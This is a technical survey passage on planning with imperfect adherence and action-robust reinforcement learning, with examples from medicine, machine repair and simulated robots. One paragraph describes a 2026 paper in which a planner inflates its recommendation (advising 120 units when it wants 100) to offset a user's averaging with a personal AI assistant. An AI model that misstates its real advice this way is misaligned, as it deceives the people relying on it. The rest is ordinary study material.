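All four versions have the same optimal value as the random model, and some deterministic advice is optimal in all of them. This is because, under the best advice, the advised action is always at least as good as the baseline's action when later returns are included. Otherwise the planner would have recommended the baseline's action. More adherence therefore never lowers the return, and the adversary can do no better than to hold adherence at $\theta$ everywhere.

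For other advice, the models can give different results. Suppose the planner gives the original advice in the five-state example and adherence can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. If the adversary has to choose one adherence level for the whole process, the return is 0.275. If it can choose a level for each state, it makes the executor follow the bad advice in State 3 every time and the other advice half the time, which lowers the return to 0.15.

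The equivalence also does not extend to random adherence that persists over time. If half of all doctors always follow the original advice and the other half never do, the average return is 0.525. It would be 0.275 if each doctor instead followed half of the advice at random. A hospital would record 50% adherence in both cases, but the advice helps in the first and does harm in the second. When each executor decides once whether to always comply or never comply, the best advice is the ordinary optimal policy, whatever the value of $\theta$. If the executor makes a separate lasting decision for each state, no general equivalence is known.

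An executor might also be willing to change its habits in only a few states. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this by letting an adversary choose at most $k$ states in which the executor follows the advice. Even evaluating a given piece of advice is then APX-hard, so no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the right answer unless P = NP. The proof translates a retail problem into this one. A shop must choose at most $k$ products to display, and customers who do not find what they want may switch to another product or leave. Each displayed product corresponds to a state in which the executor follows the advice.

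### How the best advice depends on adherence

If the planner always gives the best advice for the current adherence level $\theta$, the return never falls as $\theta$ rises. For example, if $\theta$ rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the planner can reproduce the executor's old behaviour by giving the old advice half the time and recommending the baseline the other half, so the best advice must do at least as well. The planner can also recommend the baseline all the time, so the best advice never does worse than the baseline, provided the planner's model is accurate.

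Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that increasing adherence is always beneficial, but in their model the executor's lapses do not depend on information the planner lacks. A doctor who ignores the advice only when a patient has an unrecorded allergy does better than the model predicts, and making this doctor comply more often could do harm.

The best advice changes only at a finite number of adherence levels, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and the difference between the returns of any two is either always zero or changes sign only finitely often as the adherence level $\theta$ varies. Close enough to full adherence, some ordinary optimal policy remains the best advice. In the five-state example, the uniformly optimal policy is best above $\theta=0.9$, but the original advice, which is also optimal at $\theta=1$, is not best at any level strictly between 0 and 1.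 The threshold depends on the problem. With $\gamma=0.99$, it rises from 0.9 to about 0.999.

If recommending the baseline is best at one adherence level, it is also best at every lower level. But the baseline may not be the best advice at any positive adherence level, although Grand-Clément and Pauphilet state that it always is when adherence is low enough. In the two-stage example, if the executor's baseline is always B, advising A twice earns $18+2\theta$, more than the baseline's 18 at every positive $\theta$.

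### Simulated machines and patients

In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations, an operator decides at each step whether to repair a machine or wait. A working machine earns 20 per step, a machine under normal repair 18, one under long repair 10, and a broken one nothing. The ordinary optimal policy starts repairs once the machine reaches the fifth of eight stages of wear.

In another example, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient in one of five states of health. Lower doses earn a higher reward because they are less invasive, but the patient may die. The ordinary optimal policy gives low doses in the two healthiest states and high doses in the rest.

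The table shows how much the planner can lose by giving this ordinary optimal advice instead of the best advice for the actual adherence level.

| Task | Baseline | Adherence levels with no loss | Largest loss at other levels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Machine | Never repair | 0.88 and above | 13.34% |
| Patient | Always low dose | 0.82 and above | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always medium dose | 0.51 and above | 0.97% |
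| Patient | Always high dose | 0.20 and above | close to 0% |

For a machine operator who repairs only after a breakdown, the loss was at most 0.5% when adherence was 0.35 or higher, but reached 4.01% at lower adherence. The planner therefore needs to know the executor's habits as well as the adherence level. The ordinary optimal policy is nearly the best advice for doctors who already give high doses, however often they ignore it, but it can be a noticeably poor choice for doctors who always give low doses.

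These are small, stylised problems in which the planner knows the model, the baseline and the adherence level exactly. Alibaba's warehouses provide some evidence that adjusting advice can help in practice. Sun and colleagues, whom Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, changed the recommended box sizes there for orders where workers were likely to overrule the software, and packing time fell by 4.5%. However, they used a rule of thumb rather than solving an adherence-aware MDP.

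### When the planner does not know θ or the baseline

A doctor may follow advice less often for critically ill patients. The surrogate MDP can allow for this by using a different $\theta$ for each state. Adherence may also depend on the advice itself, because people are more likely to accept small changes to what they already do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet handle this case when the baseline is deterministic. If $b(s)$ is the baseline's action, the planner advises the action that maximises

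$$\theta(s,a)\big[Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,b(s))\big],$$

which is the chance that the executor accepts the advice times the gain if it does. For example, suppose a large change in treatment would gain 10 but the doctor would accept it only 20% of the time, while a smaller change would gain 4 and the doctor would accept it 60% of the time. The planner should advise the smaller change, because its expected gain is 2.4 instead of 2.

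If the planner knows only that adherence $\theta$ lies in a certain range, it can secure the best worst-case return by planning for the lowest value, so it needs only a reliable lower bound. To evaluate advice it already has, the planner must also check higher values, because the return from fixed advice can fall as adherence rises. Suppose adherence in the five-state example is between 0.2 and 0.6. The original advice earns 0.35 at 0.2 but only 0.274 at 0.475, so testing only the lowest level would overestimate the worst-case return.

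The planner can also handle uncertainty about the baseline if it can specify a set of possible baseline behaviours for each state separately. The problem then becomes a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities (and here also the rewards) are known only to lie in a given set, and the planner optimises for the worst case in that set. If the planner allows for every possible behaviour, the baseline in effect becomes an adversary that takes control with probability $1-\theta$.

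### Learning how often the executor complies

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate $\theta$ while the executor acts. Their estimate $\hat\theta$ is the fraction of steps at which the executor has followed the advice. After each step, the method moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[\hat\theta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+(1-\hat\theta)\,Q(s',b(s'))\Big].$$

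Ordinary Q-learning would use only the maximum, as though the executor will follow all later advice. The new method works without known transition probabilities, but it requires a known, deterministic baseline.

In simulations of stock ordering and machine repair with a true $\theta$ of 0.7, the method earned more on average than ordinary Q-learning or the baseline. When $\theta$ was below 0.5, it did only slightly better than the baseline. Faros and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the correction rate shrinks over time in a suitable way. Their simulations used a constant rate of 0.9, so the proof doesn't cover them.

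Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when the advice matches the baseline, the planner can't tell whether the executor followed it, which makes the compliance rate $\theta$ difficult to estimate. If the advice and the baseline match at half of the steps and the true $\theta$ is 0.6, counting every match as compliance gives an estimate of 0.8. The planner can avoid this error by counting only the steps where the advice and the baseline differ.

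*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by instead defining adherence, $\theta(s,a)$, as the total probability that the executor takes the advised action, including when it would have done so anyway. The planner can estimate this probability directly. It can also choose to give no advice, in which case the executor follows its baseline policy.

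The first algorithm starts by assuming that the executor always complies. It plans with the highest adherence levels that are still plausible and lowers them where the data require it. If advising an action never makes the executor less likely to take it, higher adherence can only raise the optimal return, so planning with these estimates gives an upper bound on the return the planner can achieve. When only adherence is unknown, the number of episodes in which the advice yields a return more than $\epsilon$ below the optimum grows at most in proportion to $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The comparable bound for a general-purpose learning method grows with $H^3$.

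This optimism can reduce the executor's reward while the planner learns. In the five-state example with a true $\theta$ of 0.5, an optimistic planner would first recommend State 2, and the executor would earn 0.4 instead of 0.5 until the planner lowered its estimate of $\theta$ far enough. If a cautious planner knows only that adherence is at least 0.85, it plans for the worst case and recommends the baseline. The executor would have followed the baseline anyway, so the planner never finds out whether adherence is higher.

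Chen and colleagues also consider executors who find constant advice annoying. They subtract a cost $\beta$ each time the planner gives advice, so the planner gives it only where the best advice from that point on would gain at least $\beta$ over giving none for the rest of the episode. They tested this in a version of *Flappy Bird* where the player steers a bird past walls while collecting stars. With $\beta=0.3$, the planner rarely advised a simulated star-chasing player in the part with many stars and few walls, or a simulated cautious player in the part with many walls. Because the players were programmed, the test does not show whether people would find the remaining advice useful or easier to accept.

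### When advice changes the executor

A fixed $\theta$ cannot represent a patient who tires of a demanding treatment or a worker who starts to ignore frequent alerts. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do not model these cases, partly because they expect that modelling how advice changes adherence would make complex problems intractable. They also worry that any theory of why people ignore advice might be wrong.

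Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, instead give the executor an internal state, which may include trust, self-confidence and its view of the situation. This state can change after each piece of advice and affects what the executor does next. The planner cannot see the state, so it tracks how likely each possible state is. Dave and colleagues prove that the planner can track the executor and the physical system separately, and they bound the loss from using an approximate model of the executor. However, they assume that the executor never has information the planner lacks, which excludes one of the main reasons for letting people depart from advice.

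More recent work often uses a simpler hidden state. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) represents a patient's engagement by a number $x\ge 0$ and sets the probability of following treatment $a$ to $e^{-\lambda_a x}$. Each time the patient complies, $x$ rises for a while, which makes further compliance less likely. If $\lambda_a=1$, the probability is 61% at $x=0.5$ and 37% at $x=1$. The planner therefore has reason to recommend an easier treatment now and save a demanding one for later. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), compliance can also build a patient's confidence, which makes later compliance more likely. Since patients differ, the planner has to learn during treatment how each one responds.

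The planner may also do better by staying silent. *When not to help* (2025) assumes that the advice is always correct but that the user may ignore it. In that model, withholding advice can never improve the current decision, so any benefit must come later. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) concerns prompts such as a suggestion to rest in the shade for ten minutes. The planner chooses how far a worker's health must decline before it can send a prompt, and how often to send one beyond that point.

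Another approach is to give advice that the executor will want to follow. In *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, Sun and Nayyar (2026) study a planner who advises two agents with goals of their own. They solve a series of linear programs, working backwards from the last step, to find the best advice that each agent has an interest in following at every step. The planner no longer has to estimate $\theta$, but must know what the agents want.

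All the models with an adherence level assume that the executor either follows advice or ignores it, but people often compromise. A household advised to set its thermostat to 19°C might choose 20°C when it would otherwise have chosen 21°C. The conditional distribution in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* can represent this, but the planner must then learn many more probabilities.

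*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers a person who combines the planner's advice with a second opinion from their own AI assistant. If the person averages the two, a planner who wants an order of 100 units and expects the assistant to suggest 80 should recommend 120. This recommendation misstates the order the planner thinks is best, and a person who followed it exactly would order 20 units too many.

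## Planning against an adversary with limited control

To plan for partial adherence, the planner needs to know what the executor does when it doesn't follow the advice. When the executor is a machine, the planner often can't know this. An engineer may know that a robot's motor misfires about one time in ten, but not which way the arm will swing when it does. Tessler and colleagues therefore assume the worst possible disturbance, but limit how much control it has.

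### A sudden push and a constant force

In their first model, an adversary with policy $\bar\pi$ chooses the action with probability $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

The planner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return against the most harmful adversary policy $\bar\pi$. This is like planning a robot's movements when someone might suddenly push it.

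In the second model, the adversary interferes at every step, and the system receives a blend of the two actions:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a \;=\; a+\alpha(\bar a-a).$$

This is more like a constant force. For example, a robot that is heavier than it is in the planner's model moves as if something were always pulling against it.

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and a car tries to steer 10° to the left while the adversary steers 30° to the right. In the first model, the wheels turn 10° left nine times in ten and 30° right otherwise. In the second, they turn 6° left every time. The average angle is the same, but only the first car may swerve off the road. If the worst disturbance is always to the right, the planner in the second model can also compensate by steering 14.4° left, so that the wheels turn about 10° left. In the first model, steering further left doesn't prevent the occasional 30° turn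 to the right.

In the right-hand side of the formula, the size of the disturbance depends on the intended action. If the steering range is 30° either way, a car that aims straight ahead can be off by up to 3° in either direction, while one that aims 30° left can steer up to 6° too far right. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* instead sets one limit $\epsilon$ for all intended actions.

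### Replacing the baseline with the worst policy

The first model is the partial-adherence mixture with $\theta=1-\alpha$ and the worst possible policy as the baseline, so its Bellman equation is

$$V_\alpha(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q_\alpha(s,a)+\alpha\min_a Q_\alpha(s,a).$$

This value depends heavily on the worst action available, even if no real disturbance would cause it. In the two-stage example, the total is $20-2\alpha$ because the worst action is B. If each stage also had an action C that earned nothing, the adversary would always play C, and the total would fall to $20-20\alpha$. If the executor instead slipped at random with probability $\alpha$, to B or C with equal probability, the total would be $20-11\alpha$. A planner who needs at least 19 could therefore tolerate $\alpha$ up to about 0.09 with random slips, but only up to 0.05 with an adversary.

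Assuming a worst-case baseline can also change what the planner recommends. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example, the executor can reach the good final state through State 2, which gives a slightly higher reward, or through State 3, where its baseline acts correctly. A planner that assumes an adversary with $\alpha=0.5$ cannot rely on that baseline, so it recommends State 2, which guarantees a return of 0.275, over State 3, which guarantees 0.25. If the executor in fact follows its baseline half the time, this advice returns 0.4, which is above the guarantee but below the 0.5 from recommending the baseline.

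### Solving the model by policy iteration

Tessler and colleagues solve the first model by improving the two policies in turn:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and solve the resulting ordinary MDP for the planner's best policy.
2. Compute the Q-values of the resulting mixture, find the action with the lowest Q-value in each state, and move the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards those actions.

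In the two-stage example, suppose the adversary starts by always playing A. The planner's best policy is then also to always play A, which gives a total of 20. With $\eta=1$, the adversary then switches to B at both stages. The planner still does best with A, and the total is now $20-2\alpha$. Neither side can improve further.

Let $v_k$ be the value after round $k$ and $v^*_\alpha$ the value of the best policy against the worst adversary. Tessler and colleagues prove that

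$$\|v_k-v^*_\alpha\|_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1}-v^*_\alpha\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=1$, the error falls by at least 10% per round, so 22 rounds are enough to reduce it tenfold. With $\eta=0.1$, the guaranteed fall is only 1% per round, and the same reduction may take 230 rounds. Smaller steps may still be worthwhile when the Q-values are only estimates, because one bad estimate then changes the adversary's policy less.

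The second step is easy because the adversary's most harmful action does not depend on the action the planner intended. With blending, the most harmful action depends on the intended one, so the planner would have to solve a small game against the adversary in every state. The best policy may then have to be randomized, whereas the first model always has a deterministic best policy.

### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

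The first model is a special case of a robust MDP. Let $\mathcal U(s,a)$ be the set of possible rewards and next-state distributions for action $a$ in state $s$. A robust planner solves

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{(r,P)\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big].$$

The equation assumes that the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning the worst case in one place does not restrict the worst case anywhere else. In the version above, an opponent chooses separately for each state-action pair. In a weaker version, it makes one choice per state that covers all the actions there.

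Rectangularity lets the planner compute the worst case one state at a time, but it can admit combinations of transition probabilities that could never occur. Suppose a task has two steps. The first succeeds with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of completing both is at least $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. A rectangular model ignores the link between the steps and allows a probability of 0.4 at each, so its worst case is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. Similarly, a rectangular model of a robot with unknown mass could treat it as heavy when it climbs and light when it needs grip.

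To put the first action-robust model in this form, let $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contain the following reward and distribution for each action $b$ that the adversary might take:

$$(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\,r(s,b),\qquad (1-\alpha)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\alpha\,P(\cdot\mid s,b).$$

The minimum over $b$ then affects only the terms with weight $\alpha$, and the robust equation becomes the Bellman equation for $V_\alpha$. Since the worst $b$ is the same for every $a$, both versions of rectangularity give the same answer.

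Tessler and colleagues write separate sets for the rewards and the transitions, but the equivalence holds only if the reward and transition come from the same $b$. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and leads to a state worth 0, while another gives no reward and leads to a state worth 10. Without discounting, each action is worth 10. An opponent that could combine the second action's reward with the first action's next state would reduce the value to 0, which no actual action can do.

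An advantage of the action-robust model is that the planner has to specify only $\alpha$ instead of a whole set of models. But it covers only harm that some available action could cause. For example, it doesn't cover a robot sliding on an icy floor in a way that no motor command could produce.

Researchers also use robust MDPs to describe training against other kinds of attack. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker may change the model in any way that keeps it within a given distance of the original, and can interfere with both the transitions and the program's observations.

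### Simulated robots

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues tested both models on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They adapted DDPG, a method for training neural networks to control continuous movements. One network produced the intended action, a second produced the adversary's action, and a third estimated Q-values. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks or blending.

They tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2. For each setting, they trained five policies and ran each for 100 episodes without an adversary, using body masses not used in training. The first model worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The results for blending showed no clear pattern and could change sharply with small changes in the settings.

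Tessler and colleagues then used $\alpha=0.1$ for both models on other robots without further tuning. In most cases, both models did better than ordinary DDPG when random actions replaced some of the intended ones. They also did better when nothing disturbed the robot.

The objective cannot explain why training with an adversary beat ordinary DDPG when there was no disturbance, because no policy can beat the ordinary optimum in that setting. Ordinary DDPG must have fallen short of the optimum, and training with an adversary got closer to it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on details of its training. Another likely reason is that the adversary made the robot try more actions. The first model beat DDPG even without the random noise normally added for exploration, and it needed the adversary to act during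 data collection to get its full benefit. With blending, most of the benefit remained even if the adversary did not act then.

The method failed on a pole-balancing task, where the first model did worse than ordinary training. This may be because the adversary was strong enough to stop the program from ever learning to balance.

A later comparison did not find this benefit when there were no disturbances. In 2025, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* compared the 2019 methods with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and with a new method, OA-TD3. The table shows the average return with no disturbance and under the strongest attack tested. For the 2019 methods, it shows the result of the better of the two models in each case.

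| Robot | Disturbance | TD3 | 2019 methods | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | None | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 |
| Ant | Strongest attack | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | None | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
| Walker2d | Strongest attack | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | None | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper | Strongest attack | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
| HalfCheetah | Strongest attack | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

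The 2019 methods gave some protection on Walker2d and Hopper. Under a weaker attack, they scored 2,381 on Hopper, compared with 1,110 for TD3. On Ant and HalfCheetah they did badly even without an attack, which suggests that the programs never learned to move well. The 2019 experiments compared the methods with DDPG and used different disturbances, so this was not an exact repeat, but it shows that the earlier benefit does not carry over to a stronger baseline.

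OA-TD3 does not train a separate adversary. It learns a second set of Q-values that assume the worst disturbance at every later step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\pi(s')+\delta\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the disturbance, and no component of it can exceed $\epsilon$. The method searches for the worst $\delta$ with a few gradient steps. It then improves the policy on a weighted average of the ordinary and worst-case Q-values, so ordinary performance still counts. When the two goals conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each update. Without this correction, OA-TD3 scored slightly below TD3 on undisturbed Hopper and about the same on Ant.

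OA-TD3 beat TD3 on all four undisturbed robots, so robust training may sometimes improve performance even when there are no disturbances. But this benefit does not always require an adversary. On HalfCheetah, TD3 trained with purely random disturbances scored 11,167, which gave it more than half of OA-TD3's improvement over ordinary TD3.

### How much experience the learner needs

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how many episodes a program needs to learn a good policy for the first model when the rewards and transition probabilities are initially unknown.

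Their algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every Q-value. At each step, with probability $1-\alpha$ it takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and otherwise it takes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. After each episode, it updates its model and recomputes both estimates backwards from the last step. With high probability, the true worst-case value of the current policy lies between the two estimates for the starting state, so the gap between them bounds how far the policy is from the best one.

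For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value after a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the number of steps per episode. An ordinary MDP is the case $\alpha=0$, and no algorithm can learn all ordinary MDPs with fewer episodes than this, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. So in this sense, protection against the adversary costs almost no extra data. General methods for two-player games have bounds that are larger by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$. Liu and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm that doesn't build a model, but its bound grows with $H^5$. For episodes of 100 steps, that is 10,000 times as large.

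In one test, Liu and colleagues used a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. Each move subtracts 1 from the score, and a fall subtracts 100 and returns the player to the start. The shortest route passes ten squares from which one step down is a fall. If a disturbance pushes the player down 20% of the time, the player has only a $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, chance of getting past all ten. One row higher, a fall takes two such pushes in a row. They trained their program with $\alpha=0.2$ and found that it generally scored much higher than a non-robust one when disturbances occurred.

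The paper gives patients who forget or refuse medication as an example of an unreliable executor. But in a fraction $\alpha$ of the steps, its algorithm deliberately takes the action that looks worst, so it is suitable for a simulator but not for real patients.

### Planning for a trembling hand

An executor may also make predictable mistakes. A robot that reaches for one block may pick up its neighbour, but it is unlikely to throw the block across the room. Game theorists say that a player who sometimes makes an unintended move has a trembling hand. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to planning in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*. They assume that the planner knows the probability $\text{err}(a'\mid s,a)$ that the executor takes action $a'$ in state $s$ when it intends $a$. In their example, the executor takes the intended action 90% of the time and two other actions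 4% and 6% of the time.

If nothing else is uncertain, the result is again an ordinary MDP, as in the partial-adherence model, where the slip does not depend on the intended action.

The problem is harder when someone else can interfere. Yu and colleagues consider a robot that builds an arch from blocks while a person may move some of them. The planner knows the odds of a slip but has no probabilities for the person's moves. It therefore averages over the slips and assumes the worst about the person:

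$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{a'}\text{err}(a'\mid s,a)\min_{s'\in F(s,a')}V(s').$$

$V(s)$ is the probability of completing the task, and $F(s,a')$ is the set of states the person could bring about after the robot takes $a'$. Suppose that after the person's worst response, the chance of success is 0.8 if the robot took the intended action, 0.5 if it made the first slip, and 0.2 if it made the second. With the error rates above, the intended action has a value of $0.9\times0.8+0.04\times0.5+0.06\times0.2=0.752$.

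The minimum is inside the sum because the person responds to what the robot actually did. This makes the equation easier to solve than the one for a general robust MDP, where the planner has to find the worst probability distribution for each state and action.

Yu and colleagues had to limit the number of times the person could intervene, because otherwise the person could undo the robot's work forever. With five blocks and at most three interventions, the model had 1,724 states and the planner took about 46 seconds to find the best policy. With at most eight interventions, the model had 3,879 states and the planner took about 347 seconds.

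### Limiting the number of disturbances

Letting the adversary take over at each step with probability $\alpha$ limits its control only on average. If $\alpha=0.01$ and a task has 100 steps, the adversary takes over once on average, but there is a 26% chance that it does so at least twice. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a policy's breaking point as the number of times an adversary must override the policy before it fails to meet its requirement.

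One argument for planning against an adversary with limited control is that averaging over random errors can hide how easily a policy fails, while planning against an adversary with unlimited control can rule out efficient plans unnecessarily. For example, a drone can take a short route close to some trees or a longer one further away. Both routes reach the target in calm weather, but a single gust on the short route could cause a crash.

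The breaking point can be measured as the maximum number of times the adversary interferes in any single run or as the average over runs. In one example, the policy must reach a target with probability above 0.4. The adversary must be allowed to interfere twice per run to break the policy, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. The expected breaking point is only 1.1, because the adversary can still break the policy by always interfering in the first state and interfering in the second only 20% of the time.

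A limit on the total number of overrides is not rectangular, because an override in one state leaves fewer for the others. The planner can get around this by adding the number of remaining overrides, $i$, to the state. The highest success probability that the planner can guarantee is then

$$V_i(s)=\min\Big\{\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s'),\ \min_d\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,d)V_{i-1}(s')\Big\},$$

where $d$ ranges over the possible disturbances. The first term is for a step without interference, and the second is for an override, which leaves $i-1$. With $i=0$, only the first term applies.

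The best policy may depend on how many overrides the adversary has left. Grover and colleagues give an example in which a policy that counts overrides has a breaking point of 2 and no memoryless policy performs as well. A controller can count overrides only if it can detect them.

Some policies withstand any finite number of overrides. For example, if a robot needs only one undisturbed step to reach its charger, the adversary has to keep interfering forever to stop it. For these policies, Grover and colleagues measure how often the adversary has to interfere in the long run.

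For a given memoryless policy, a computer can check in polynomial time whether the expected breaking point is at least a given value. For the worst-case breaking point, the paper shows only that the problem is in PSPACE. Both measures count all overrides equally, so a light gust uses as much of the adversary's budget as a complete motor failure.

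## When random choices change the result

The executor may choose among the permitted actions at random, and the planner may randomize either its advice or the set of permitted actions. In the two-stage example, where action A earns 10 at each stage and action B earns 9, an executor who chooses at random can do no more harm than one who always picks B, and random advice can't do better than advising A at both stages. But a planner who decides at random whether to permit B can offer it under requirements that would otherwise rule it out.

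### An executor who chooses at random

Suppose the planner has fixed the permitted sets and cares only about the expected return. Let $W_0(s)=0$, and let $W_N(s)$ be the worst-case value over $N$ steps:

$$W_N(s)=\min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{N-1}(s')\Big].$$

Now take any compliant policy $\pi$, which may choose at random and may depend on the whole history $h$. Let $V_N(h)$ be its expected return over the next $N$ steps, starting from the state $s$ in which $h$ ends. If $V_{N-1}$ is never below $W_{N-1}$, then

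$$V_N(h)\ \ge\ \sum_{a\in\Pi(s)}\pi(a\mid h)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{N-1}(s')\Big]\ \ge\ W_N(s).$$

The second inequality holds because an average is never below the smallest number in it. Since $V_0$ and $W_0$ are both zero, the result follows for every $N$ by induction. It also holds in an endless process with discounting, because the steps after the first $N$ matter less and less as $N$ grows. The deterministic, memoryless executor who takes the minimising action in every state reaches this lower limit exactly.

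The planner therefore needs to check only deterministic, memoryless executors. This holds even when the model is uncertain, because the argument applies to each possible model separately. It also holds for the undiscounted requirements that Dräger and colleagues study, where an opponent with memory can break a requirement only if a memoryless one can.

The proof assumes that the executor can take the worst action in one state whatever it does in the others. A cap on the number of deviations breaks this assumption. Suppose the executor in the two-stage example may take B at most 0.5 times per run on average. A deterministic executor can never take B, so the total is 20. An executor that tosses a coin to decide whether to take B at one stage can lower the expected total to 19.5.

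If the cap applies to every single run, the executor may need memory instead. For example, a robot might pass the same junction twice but be allowed only one wrong turn. A memoryless, deterministic executor turns the wrong way both times or never, so a planner who checks only such executors will miss the harm that one wrong turn can do. The proof works again if the state includes the number of remaining deviations.

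Whether random choices change the result also depends on the planner's criterion. Suppose the planner permits B at both stages and wants a predictable total. Any given deterministic executor produces the same total every time, but the total varies if the executor tosses coins. A limit on the variance of the total could therefore hold for every deterministic executor and fail for a random one.

### Random advice

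When the executor follows advice with a known probability, the planner gains nothing by randomising, because it only has to advise the action with the highest Q-value. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is also optimal when an adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$, because the planner's choice and the adversary's contribute separately to the expected return. This separation also means that the planner loses nothing if the adversary knows its policy in advance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet similarly prove that when an adversary sets the adherence level anywhere between $\theta$ and 1, the planner can guarantee the same return whether it commits to its advice before or after the adversary chooses.

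When the adversary's action blends with the planner's, the two choices no longer separate. Suppose there is a single step, the actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and the reward is the size of the executed action, ignoring its sign. With $\alpha=0.5$, the system executes the average of the planner's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$. If the planner always chooses the same $a$, the adversary can choose $b=-a$, so the executed action is 0 and so is the reward. If the planner instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected reward is

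$$\tfrac12\left|\tfrac{1+b}{2}\right|+\tfrac12\left|\tfrac{-1+b}{2}\right|=\tfrac{1+b}{4}+\tfrac{1-b}{4}=\tfrac12$$

for every $b$ the adversary can choose. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that always plays 0 halves the planner's action.

Randomising helps even against a weaker adversary. With $\alpha=0.1$, the best fixed choice guarantees 0.8 and the coin toss guarantees 0.9. Tessler and colleagues show the same with a reward equal to the square of the executed action. At $\alpha=0.1$, the fixed choice then guarantees 0.64 and the coin toss 0.81.

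Randomizing helps only if the adversary must act before it sees how the coin landed. If it could see the planner's action first, it could always cancel it, and the guarantee would fall back to 0 at $\alpha=0.5$. Wind doesn't respond to the coin toss, but a person pushing against a robot might.

The benefit of random choices also depends on having good actions on both sides of a bad one. If the reward is a concave function of the executed action, the average of two actions earns at least the average of their rewards, so the planner can replace any random choice with its mean and lose nothing. The reward is usually concave when a car has to hold a certain steering angle, but not when an obstacle is straight ahead, because steering left and steering right may both be safe while their average causes a collision. In longer tasks, the same test applies to the Q-values.

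Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks that output a single action for each state. These networks could not represent the random policies that blending may require, so the blending experiments may have missed the best policies. They also tried updating the adversary's network more often than the planner's. In theory, this should not change the final result in the takeover model, but performance fell, possibly because the planner's network received fewer updates in the same number of training steps.

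### Random permissions

Now suppose the planner in the two-stage example needs an expected total of at least 19.2. Permitting B at either stage gives a worst case of 19, so no fixed rule can permit it. But the planner can draw the permitted set at random and permit B at one stage with probability 0.8. The worst case is then

$$0.8\times19+0.2\times20=19.2.$$

If forbidding B adds a penalty of 1 at each stage, the best fixed rule has a penalty of 2 and the random rule 1.2. The executor doesn't have to take B when the random rule allows it, so it may take B in anywhere from none to 80% of runs.

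The planner must prevent the executor from repeating the draw. If a doctor could reopen the patient's record until B appeared, the doctor could always choose B, and the worst case would be 19. The guarantee also holds only on average over draws. In the 80% of runs where the executor may choose B, the worst total is still 19, so the rule doesn't help a planner who needs at least 19.2 in every run.

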